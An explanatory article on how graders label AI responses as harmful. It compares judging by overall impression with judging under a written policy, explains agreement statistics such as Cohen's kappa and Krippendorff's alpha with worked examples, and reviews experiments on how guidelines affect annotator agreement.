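# Do graders agree more about harm when they follow a written policy? Agreement, consistency and correctness of harmlessness labels

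## Two ways to decide whether an AI response is harmful

A harmlessness label records a judgment that an AI model's response is harmful or not, or that it is less harmful than another response to the same message. Content moderators give the same sort of label to social media posts. Graders are the people or AI models that give these labels. Human graders, known as annotators, may be crowdworkers doing small paid tasks online or a company's own safety staff. Model graders are AI models that read a response and output a label.

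Developers use the labels in three ways. First, to train a chatbot, a company collects thousands of labels and fits a reward model, which predicts how a grader would judge a new response. The company then trains the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. Second, developers use labels to build new graders. OpenAI has an internal tool called Safety Reasoner that reviews content against safety policies, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that training began by rewarding the tool for matching the correct judgments of human experts. Third, developers use labels to score models in safety tests, where the main result is often just the share of responses that the graders passed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the quality of the labels therefore affects both how models behave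 and what developers decide to do with them.

### One question about a painkiller

Suppose a grader has to decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. A user has asked what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. The chatbot gives the amount at which poisoning becomes likely, warns that a person can feel fine for hours after an overdose, and urges anyone who has taken that much to call emergency services at once.

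The quickest way to get a label is to ask a grader that question directly. This is overall-impression labelling, in which the grader decides from a personal sense of harm, with little or no written definition. Model graders get such questions too. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instructed a model grader to use its "overall judgement" and answer yes or no, with a few hints about what to look for: offensive or discriminatory content, help with a dangerous or illegal act, and careless advice on important matters.

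Two sensible people could easily disagree about the painkiller. One pictures a teenager in crisis who lacks only the number, and answers "harmful", while the other pictures a parent who has just found a toddler with an open packet, and answers "harmless". Neither has misread anything, but the label doesn't show which person the grader had in mind, so a developer looking at the two answers later can't tell what the disagreement was about.

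Now give the same two people a short policy, invented here for illustration:

1. A response violates the policy if it states an amount or a method that people could use to injure themselves.
2. A response violates the policy if it tells a particular person what dose to take without sending that person to a doctor or pharmacist.

*Exception to clause 1:* a response may give general safety information about a medicine if it also explains how to get emergency help.

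This is policy-based labelling. The grader decides only whether the response violates the written policy, not whether it is harmful in some broad sense. Each separately stated condition or exception is a clause, and the verdict is the final label the grader reaches by combining the answers to the clauses. Here the response meets the condition in clause 1, because it states an amount. It does not meet the condition in clause 2, because it recommends no dose to anyone. The exception then applies, so the verdict is "harmless". The grader who was thinking of the teenager has to give the same verdict, even if they feel uneasy about it.

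Graders can still disagree. A hurried grader may stop at clause 1 and answer "harmful". A careful one may reach the exception and decide that an exact toxic dose is too specific to count as "general" information. But the causes of these disagreements are easier to trace than those of the disagreement over the teenager and the toddler. Training might fix the hurried grader's reading mistake, and the policy's writer could replace the vague word that the careful grader found.

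### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which invites annotators to give their personal views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks every annotator to apply one view set out in the guidelines. The wording of the question can differ only slightly between the two. For hate speech, they used "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" for descriptive labelling and "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines, for prescriptive labelling.

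They hold that neither approach is "inherently superior", because the two produce data for different uses. A researcher who wants to know how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive data, which is in effect a very fine-grained survey. An engineer at a social media company needs a model that applies the company's content policy, and a survey of people's opinions won't train one.

Disagreement also means something different under each approach. If 60 people out of 100 call the painkiller answer harmful when asked for their personal view, the split may reflect real differences in their views. Averaging the labels would then hide what the survey set out to measure. Some of the labels may also be mistakes, but these are hard to tell from real differences when there is no correct answer to check against. If the same 100 people split 60 to 40 while applying one policy, either some of them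 misapplied it or the policy was inadequate. Röttger and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement as a call to action.

A descriptive dataset that aims to represent a population may need dozens or even hundreds of annotators for every item, which few projects can afford. A prescriptive dataset requires someone to choose which view goes into the guidelines, and that choice can exclude people who weren't consulted. But the chosen view is written down, so outsiders can read and criticize it. Guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment.

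Röttger and colleagues warn against collecting labels without first deciding whether the dataset should record a range of views or encode a single one. Annotators who get loose instructions answer partly from personal belief and partly from a guess at what the client wants, so the dataset does neither. This can easily happen when annotators label by overall impression. Their impressions are descriptive data only if someone keeps the separate answers and treats them as opinions. A developer training a chatbot usually wants one label per response, and so treats the impressions as if they were judgements made under a shared standard.

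### From intuitions to policies that a grader reads

Anthropic collected one of the best-known harmlessness datasets in roughly this way, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model, tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two responses. The main batch held about 42,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then used them to train preference models, a type of reward model that learns which of two responses people favour.

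Bai and colleagues deliberately left harm undefined and let crowdworkers interpret it "as they see fit". They argued that human feedback is most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise, and they hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Staff did discuss difficult edge cases with a regular group of crowdworkers over Slack, and one message suggested treating factual errors about vital information as harmful. But no written rule set the threshold for harm, and when the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', they found poor agreement.

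Graders who compare two responses decide only which is more harmful. Nearly anyone would mark a painkiller answer without the emergency advice as more harmful than one with it, but the second could still be harmful. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset by reading about 4,200 conversations that ended in the response crowdworkers had favoured as less harmful. They judged 43.7% of these responses harmful anyway, chosen only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a useful answer. Only 11.8% did what one would hope for, which was to refuse on safety grounds or explain why the request was a problem. The auditors put part of the blame on the missing definition of harm. The design of the task must have mattered too, since crowdworkers had to elicit bad output and then choose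 between two examples of it, and a better definition would not have given them a good response to choose.

Later the same year, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried named rules instead. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how they trained a chatbot called Sparrow on 23 short rules, each understandable without other context. A participant saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated whether it had, on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". Google's earlier LaMDA project had also collected labels for individual rules, but had not used them rule by rule to reduce violations.

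One of Sparrow's rules closely fits the painkiller example. Under this rule, the chatbot must not give an impression of medical authority and should "suggest asking a doctor" instead of offering medical advice, but it may answer general questions about biology and medicine. An in-house legal expert helped with the wording. A rater would still have to decide whether a toxic dose is general knowledge or advice, the same problem as in the invented policy. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that raters sometimes disagreed about violations and that some requirements were ambiguous.

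They also ran a comparison that gives some support to judging harm by impression. Some participants got a single catch-all rule against statements that "could be considered harmful" and looked for violations of it. At least 19 of 566 such conversations contained harms that none of the specific harm rules covered. That is a small share, but a grader who followed only the specific rules would have to pass those conversations.

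Sparrow's training included a reward model that was given a conversation and the text of one rule at a time, and predicted whether the chatbot had followed that rule. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* still used human labels to teach the model to be helpful, but its feedback on harmlessness came from an AI model working from written principles. A year later, Meta released a grader that takes a whole policy at once. The policy lists numbered categories of violation and describes what is safe and unsafe in each. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the grader to output "safe" or "unsafe", and then any categories violated.

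For some training examples, the researchers deleted from the policy every category that the example violated and changed its label to "safe", but left the text the same. This taught the model to label a text "unsafe" only if it violated the policy supplied with it, however harmful the text was.

*Llama Guard*'s sample policy also differs from the invented policy on the painkiller question. It prohibits information on methods of self-harm. Once people express or imply an intent to harm themselves, it also treats any response as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive", unless the response links to suitable health resources. The label could therefore depend on whether the bare question implies such an intent, which the invented policy doesn't address. Two graders could give the same response opposite labels if they used different policies, even if each applied theirs perfectly.

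The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, work the same way. They take a policy and a piece of content, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A conventional safety classifier isn't given the policy and instead infers the rule from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy text, but the newer method lets a developer change the policy without retraining anything. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another grader of this type, shows the drawback. The model must enforce any rule the developer adds, and it may label a risk "safe" if the current policy doesn't cover it.

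Both methods are in use, but companies that publish safety scores mostly rely on written policies. For GPT-5, OpenAI used model graders to check output against the relevant company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports the share of responses that the company's safety policies do not disallow. It also warns that these scores are generally not comparable with those in older reports, because policies and graders change over time. Anthropic now trains its models towards values in a document it calls a constitution, and tests them on requests in areas that its usage policy covers. It also still uses crowdworkers, whose tasks include preference selection and safety evaluation, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside the companies' own tests, Oesterling and colleagues note that two popular public safety datasets,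 BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide safe-or-unsafe labels without detailed guidelines for applying them.

The case for a written policy assumes that it makes graders agree more and that their labels are better when they do. Either assumption can fail without the other. Suppose a company deletes the exception from the painkiller policy. Every grader who reads carefully will now give the label "harmful" to an answer that might get a poisoned person to hospital in time. The graders would agree almost perfectly, but the label would arguably be wrong.

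## How agreement between graders is measured

The simplest measure of agreement between graders is raw agreement. With two graders, this is the share of items that both gave the same label. If two people label 100 chatbot responses and match on 92, their raw agreement is 92%.

With more than two graders, some may agree on an item while others don't, so researchers usually count the pairs of labels that match. Suppose three people label the painkiller answer, and two call it harmful while the third calls it harmless. Three people make three pairs, and only one pair matches, so agreement on that item is one third. The average over all items is the group's raw agreement.

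One unusual grader can lower the average agreement of a whole group. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. On average, two obstetricians agree on 73% of the traces. But one obstetrician calls traces abnormal nearly twice as often as the others, and without that person average agreement rises to 88%. One very strict grader of chatbot responses could have the same effect, so it helps to check each pair's agreement before attributing a low average to the policy.

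### Correcting for chance

Graders sometimes agree by chance. Two graders who choose between "harmful" and "safe" by tossing coins will agree on about half the items, and two who guess but both heavily favour one label will agree far more often. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who guessed at those rates would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

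Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the amount by which two graders' agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could have exceeded chance. It is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. The formula estimates chance agreement by multiplying the share of items that one grader called harmful by the share that the other called harmful, doing the same for "safe", and adding the two results.

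Here are two invented sets of 100 responses. In the first, harmful labels are rare:

| | Grader B: harmful | Grader B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: harmful | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Grader A: safe | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The graders agree on 2 + 90 = 92 responses, so raw agreement is 92%. Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), which is about 0.29.

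In the second set, each grader calls half the responses harmful:

| | Grader B: harmful | Grader B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: harmful | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Grader A: safe | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is again 92%. But chance agreement is now only 0.5, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, give a similar pair of tables, with 90% raw agreement in both and kappas of −0.05 and 0.80. They regard the gap as a problem with kappa, because they want to conclude that the graders agreed substantially in both cases. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, because reliable graders have to be able to tell the categories apart, and people can agree a lot without doing so when one category is very common.

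For harm labels, Artstein and Poesio seem to have the better argument. In the first set, a third grader who marked every response "safe" without reading any would match grader A on 94 responses, more than grader B did, yet kappa for that pair would be 0. Graders A and B, who did read the responses, flagged ten between them and agreed on only two of those. A developer trying to find harmful responses should worry about that low overlap, even though the two graders agreed on 92% of responses overall.

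### When a policy changes how often graders say "harmful"

A policy can change the share of harmful labels as well as the amount of agreement. Suppose two graders first label 100 responses by overall impression. Each calls 30 harmful, and they agree on 20 of those. Raw agreement is 80% and kappa is about 0.52. They then label the same responses under a policy with generous exceptions. Each calls only six harmful, and the first table above shows the counts.

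Raw agreement rose from 80% to 92%, while kappa fell from 0.52 to 0.29. Both calculations are correct, so someone who reported only one of them could conclude that the policy worked or that it backfired, depending on which they chose. The graders now disagree about 8 responses instead of 20, but when one of them calls a response harmful, the other is less likely to agree. Which change matters more depends on what the labels are for, and readers need the full table of counts to decide.

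The same effect makes it hard to compare kappas from different datasets. A large share of a chatbot's responses may be harmful when crowdworkers try to provoke it into bad behaviour, while a sample of everyday conversations may contain hardly any harmful responses. The same graders, working with the same care, could easily get a much lower kappa on the everyday sample. So if a policy-based dataset has a kappa of 0.7 and an impression-based one has 0.5, the policy isn't necessarily the reason for the difference.

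### More graders, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa allows any number of graders, and different people can label different items, which suits crowdwork. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every item. Its observed agreement is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that match. To calculate chance agreement, it pools everyone's labels, squares each category's share of the total and adds the squares.

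Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older statistic that also pools the labels, rather than Cohen's kappa. If one grader is strict and another is lenient, Cohen's formula gives a slightly lower figure for chance agreement, and so a slightly higher kappa. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the aim is to learn whether other people could reproduce the labels, since differences in strictness make labels harder to reproduce. In practice the two methods usually give similar results, and the gap shrinks as the number of graders grows.

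Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha still works when some graders have skipped some items. On a graded scale like the one Sparrow's raters used, it can also give more weight to a disagreement between opposite ends than to one between neighbouring points, whereas ordinary kappa treats both as equally bad. But the researcher has to choose the weights, and different choices give different alphas for the same labels.

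For harmful-or-safe labels with none missing, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, and both are about 0.29 in the first table. Alpha is therefore just as sensitive to rare labels, which is how model graders in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) could have 99% raw agreement but an alpha of 0.05 on one question.

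### F1 as an agreement score

People who build classifiers often report F1 instead. To calculate it, treat grader A's labels as the reference for a moment. Precision is the share of B's harmful labels that A also gave, and recall is the share of A's harmful labels that B also gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. In terms of the counts:

F1 = 2 × both harmful / (2 × both harmful + only A harmful + only B harmful)

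F1 stays the same when you swap the graders, so it can measure agreement even when neither grader is an authority. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that it equals the "proportion of positive agreement" used in medical research. F1 is 4/12 (0.33) in the first table and 92/100 (0.92) in the second.

F1 leaves out the responses that both graders called safe. This helps when harm is rare, because 90 easy "safe" labels can't raise the score. But *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of agreement statistics, describes ignoring agreement on negatives as a fundamental difference between F1 and the other measures. F1 also has no correction for chance, so two graders who each called a random 90% of responses harmful would get an F1 of about 0.9. The score also depends on which label counts as positive. In the first table, F1 for "safe" is 0.96.

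### Whether graders agree with themselves

Self-consistency is how often one grader gives the same label when the same item, or an equivalent one, comes up again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measure it in model graders by showing them translations and paraphrases of a response. It is better to wait before asking people again, because someone who sees an item twice in one sitting may remember the first answer.

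For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English. Each labelled 96 social media posts as hateful or not, half in English and half in German. The labelling was descriptive, with only a one-sentence definition of hateful speech and two examples as guidance. Two to eight weeks later, the annotators labelled the same posts again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. Twenty-eight finished both rounds, and the results cover the 22 of them who also passed every attention check.

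These annotators repeated their own earlier label only 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Consistency was slightly higher when the language changed (76.9%) than when it stayed the same (72.3%). The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that offensive words feel weaker in a second language. They suspect that 96 posts were too few to separate the effect of language from other factors.

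Individual scores ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest score is strange because guessing at random would give about 50%. The researchers shuffled the order of the two answer options, so perhaps this person mixed them up in one of the rounds.

Pairs of different annotators matched on 64.2% of labels, so they differed about 36% of the time, while individuals differed from their own earlier labels about 25% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals being inconsistent. If so, a policy could raise agreement by making each person more consistent, without changing anyone's mind about what is hateful. The experiment can't test this, because everyone had the same brief definition. Abercrombie and colleagues mention an earlier project on abusive language in which self-consistency reached a kappa of 0.89, but its annotators were experts under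 closer supervision, so the instructions may have contributed little.

Self-consistency also helps explain why graders disagree about an item. If each grader labels the item the same way every time but graders disagree with each other, the item probably divides opinion, and the policy's writer has to choose a side. If graders also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, and a clearer clause or more context might help.

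### What an agreement report needs

A kappa of 0.6 means little unless the paper also reports how the researchers chose the items and the share of harmful labels, preferably with the full table of counts. The choice of items matters because leaving out borderline cases can raise agreement. Papers often omit these details. James cites Klie and colleagues' review of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers reported kappa without accounting for label imbalance or sample size.

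Two graders may happen to share an odd reading of the policy, so Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two.

Readers also need to know whether the graders conferred. If the graders discussed the items or settled them by majority vote, readers can't tell from the final labels whether another group would independently reach the same result. Adding rules to the instructions partway through grading causes a similar problem. Graders can still calibrate by discussing a shared sample to align their reading of the policy, but the team should then measure agreement on new items that people label alone.

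Finally, a report needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the figure might have changed with a different sample. The standard large-sample method gives a 95% interval for kappa from about −0.07 to 0.65 for the first table above, and from 0.73 to 0.95 for the second. Both sets contain 100 responses, but the first interval is wider because that kappa depends on a handful of harmful labels. Vanbelle and colleagues estimate that if raw agreement is around 80% and about 35% of cases are abnormal, a study needs 144 cases with three observers, or 95 with eight, for an interval no more than ten percentage points wide. They also warn that many statistics packages calculate the interval as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make it too narrow.

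### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers describe their kappas using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. It calls values up to 0.20 "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". By this scale, agreement is "fair" in the first table and "almost perfect" in the second, although the graders disagreed on eight responses in each. The interval for the first table's kappa runs from below zero to the "substantial" range.

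Researchers in computational linguistics have mostly used a stricter rule from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha. Under this rule, scores of 0.8 or higher count as good reliability, and scores from 0.67 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Di Eugenio and Glass complain that the field adopted these numbers "without question", when Krippendorff had offered them only as a plausible standard. He later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Di Eugenio and Glass also give an example with two graders and 150 items where Cohen's method gives 0.672 and the pooled method gives 0.663, so whether the labels meet the 0.67 threshold depends on the formula.

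Some evidence supports aiming for 0.8. *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* (Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier, 2023) simulated five graders who made various kinds of mistakes, then trained classifiers on their labels. It recommends an alpha of at least 0.8, although a high alpha could still hide mistakes that the graders shared. Every simulated dataset had 20% positive items, so the same cutoff may not suit a dataset with 2% or 50%. Artstein and Poesio also found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality. But they call deciding what level is adequate "little more than a black art" and doubt that one cutoff fits every purpose.

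A researcher who wants to know whether a policy helps doesn't need a cutoff. If similar graders label the same responses with and without the policy, the researcher can compare the two results and check whether the difference is larger than the uncertainty in each.

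## Experiments that change the instructions and keep the items fixed

To find out whether a written policy raises agreement, researchers need to keep the items the same, because agreement also depends on the items. In *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a policy-based safety grader, three annotators applied one safety policy to nine sets of AI responses. Their Fleiss' kappa was 1.0 on two of the sets and 0.475 on another.

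Only a few experiments give similar people the same items with different instructions, and they mostly use social media posts.

### Sixty people and 200 posts

Röttger and colleagues ran such an experiment to illustrate their distinction between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. They took 200 Twitter posts from an older hate speech dataset, choosing only posts on which the original three annotators had split two to one. They recruited 60 crowdworkers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled whether each post was hateful, and all three saw the same posts in the same order.

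The researchers asked one group whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and told them to ignore what other people might think. They asked another group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, told them to set their own feelings aside, and gave them a link to detailed guidelines. The remaining group got the same question about criteria but only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets people for belonging to one.

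| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Raw agreement of 73.9% is roughly what you'd get if 20 people split 17 to 3 on every post. A 19-to-1 split on every post would give 90%, and the group with guidelines agreed more often than that. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large between the guidelines group and the personal-feeling group would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

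The last column comes from rearranging the kappa formula:

chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the guidelines group this is (0.937 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.71. For the personal-feeling group it is (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.67.

A change in label frequency explains very little of the gain, unlike in the earlier invented example of a generous policy. Chance agreement rose by about 4 percentage points, while raw agreement rose by 20. If chance agreement had stayed at 0.67, kappa would have been slightly higher, at about 0.81. The figures also imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of labels in the personal-feeling group and 17% in the guidelines group, though the formula doesn't identify which label that was.

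People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal views, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views, even when the question is about criteria.

### A definition above every tweet

An earlier experiment had found that a definition had little effect. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. They randomly assigned 25 people to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start of the survey and above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

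Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. For the hate speech question, an alpha in that range means pairs of people agreed on 60% to 70% of their labels.

The definition did change some answers. People who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. They gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition.

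A more mundane explanation is that the definition was Twitter's own rule and opened with "You may not". Anyone who had just decided that a tweet broke this rule had little reason to say Twitter should keep it, even if they disagreed with the rule. Either way, people took the definition into account and still didn't agree more. The definition also hardly changed which tweets looked worst, since the share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the groups.

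With only 20 tweets, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but its result matches that of the short-definition group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Even the six researchers, who knew the definitions in the literature, reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets, with two researchers per tweet.

Ross and colleagues give an example that helps explain this: "the refugees will live off our money". Most people would accept that this is a generalisation, and probably an unfair one, but they could still disagree about whether it is an attack. Twitter's definition covers people who "directly attack" others because of traits such as ethnicity or religion, and knowing that definition well doesn't resolve the disagreement. Detailed guidelines can resolve it by stating whether claims about a group living off taxpayers count. The same rule then covers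 every similar post, which might be why the guidelines had such a large effect on 200 posts from a single dataset.

In *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 datasets of abusive language and found that only 16 gave annotators detailed guidelines. Low agreement in the others may be partly due to the lack of such guidelines.

### Later experiments with a clearer or broader policy

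The closest thing to a replication is a political science experiment. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the instructions for judging whether a text is about an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. They randomly assigned 10 crowdworkers to the old instructions and 12 to the new ones, and both groups labeled the same 20 texts.

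Alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.36. The published figures imply that pairs of workers matched on about 54% of labels under the old instructions and 69% under the new ones. Chance agreement was about 51% in both groups, so label frequency doesn't explain the gain, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. An alpha of 0.36 is still poor, but the researchers had deliberately made the task hard by drawing half of the texts from those on which AI models had disagreed most.

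The three researchers improved more, from 0.27 to 0.64 on 100 texts. But they had developed the new instructions themselves and had already labelled the same texts once, so the crowdworkers' results are the better test of the instructions.

The crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers rose much less than their agreement with each other. It went from 60% to 66%, which could be due to chance. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in model graders. After the rubric was reworded, they agreed more with each other but no more with humans.

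Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 deleted Facebook posts from Arab users, most of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten annotators from Arab countries judged each post against Facebook's Community Standards, translated into Arabic, and then said whether they personally thought it should be removed. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.522 under the standards and 0.366 for personal opinion.

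Raw agreement rose much less than kappa. Annotators answered "yes" 40.6% of the time under the standards and 28.8% of the time when giving their opinion, so chance agreement was about 0.52 and 0.59. Putting these numbers into the kappa formula gives raw agreement of about 77% under the standards and 74% for opinion. More than half of the rise in kappa therefore comes from the change in how often people said "yes". The number of unanimous posts also changed little, with all ten annotators giving the same answer on 169 posts under the standards and 161 when giving their opinion.

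Two other weaknesses may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. Annotators always answered the questions about the standards first, so the standards were fresh in their minds when they gave their opinions, which may have narrowed the gap. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 80% on test posts that clearly broke or clearly followed the standards. The remaining annotators had already shown that they read the standards roughly as the researchers did, which may have widened the gap.

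One reason Facebook's standards had so much less effect than the hate speech guidelines may be that the version the annotators saw was broad but not detailed. It had 24 sub-rules, each explained in about a sentence. One sub-rule covered praise or support for people involved in terrorism but didn't mention prayers for the dead. Among the deleted posts was a prayer for the late founder of Hamas. Magdy and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have read the prayer as support for terrorism, while the annotators saw it as ordinary human decency.

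Before-and-after comparisons are more common than experiments but harder to interpret. In *HarmPot* (2024), agreement about how much offline harm a post could cause rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after the researchers clarified their guidelines. But they had also merged some categories and added others, and annotators may have improved with practice.

### What else could explain the gains

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, asking about "the criteria for hate speech" wasn't enough to produce agreement. The short-definition group got that question too, and its kappa was 0.15, compared with 0.78 for the guidelines group. But the two groups differed in more than the guidelines. The guidelines group's prompt also asked for objective judgments and told people to disregard their feelings, and the printed prompt for the short-definition group doesn't include this instruction. That instruction could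 explain some of the gain, although it seems unlikely to explain a gain this large.

The guidelines differ from a definition in several ways at once. They are longer, explain more and decide more cases in advance. Röttger and colleagues recommend that guidelines include illustrative examples, but their experiment had no group that received the same rules without examples, so it doesn't measure how much examples add. This matters to developers because examples take time to write and might lead graders to match surface details instead of applying the rule.

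Annotators may also slow down and put in more effort because a long document makes the task seem serious. The length could also put some people off. Annotators were free to withdraw at any point, and if impatient people quit the guidelines group more often, those who stayed would probably have agreed more under any instructions.

Even the layout of the task can matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared several formats for labelling the same tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Some annotators saw all the options on one screen, while others labelled every tweet for one category and then every tweet for the other. The format affected the performance of models later trained on the labels. An experiment that puts the policy on a separate page or splits it into several questions therefore changes the format as well as the policy.

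Agreement also depends on who the graders are. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) compared expert annotators with crowdworkers using the same guidelines, and the experts agreed with each other more on all six tasks. A company that introduces a detailed policy and hires trained reviewers at the same time can't tell how much of any improvement came from the policy.

The effect would probably be smaller in everyday work, because all 200 of Röttger and colleagues' posts had already divided annotators, which left plenty of disagreement to remove. They note that datasets of clear hate and clear non-hate can reach very high agreement even with minimal guidelines. In typical traffic, where most items are easy, a policy might add only a few points of raw agreement, though developers most need a policy for the contested items.

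### From tweets to AI responses

The tweets in Röttger and colleagues' experiment were at most 140 characters long, and annotators judged each one on its own. An AI response can be several paragraphs long, and its harmfulness often depends on the user's message. It can also be partly harmful, for example if it refuses a request in the first sentence and then gives half of the information, which is a case that hate speech guidelines don't need to cover.

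Graders make mistakes with AI responses that they could hardly make with tweets. *PAM* (2025), which describes a method for training moderation filters on custom policies, reports a pilot in which experienced annotators had a written policy and a rubric. They tended to confuse a response's general quality with its compliance, and they marked responses down for faults in the user's message, such as clumsy phrasing. A policy would need to address these habits directly. The annotators took about five minutes per item, far longer than most people would spend on a tweet.

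Some evidence also suggests that close cases stay hard when people can see the rule. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each sampled item with the relevant safety rule on screen. On AI responses written to fall close to the boundary of a rule, individual annotators matched the dataset's label only 72.6% of the time. A model generated those labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes. Still, agreement on borderline responses may be lower than the 94% in the hate speech result.

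No published experiment appears to have had people label the same AI responses both by overall impression and under a detailed harm policy. *BabelSafe* used a policy but had no group judging by impression. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people who judged by their own standards, but it had no group applying a policy, and the items were prompts instead of responses.

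The nearest design concerns how well models follow instructions. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset called InfoBench, in which three experts gave each AI output an overall score from one to five and also answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction. Replacing those questions with the clauses of a harm policy would give something close to the missing experiment. It would need separate groups of graders for the overall scores and the policy questions, though, because graders who had already answered detailed questions about a response could no longer give their first impression of it.

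A good version of this experiment would use a few hundred AI responses, each shown with the user's message. Some would come from ordinary use and others would be borderline cases, and the researchers would report results for the two sets separately. They would randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would say whether they personally find each response harmful, and two would say whether it violates the policy. Within each pair, one group would read a short definition and the other the full policy. If the full policy raised agreement even among people giving personal opinions, then reading it must have changed how they saw the responses. If it raised agreement only among people asked about violations, they were probably setting their own views aside.

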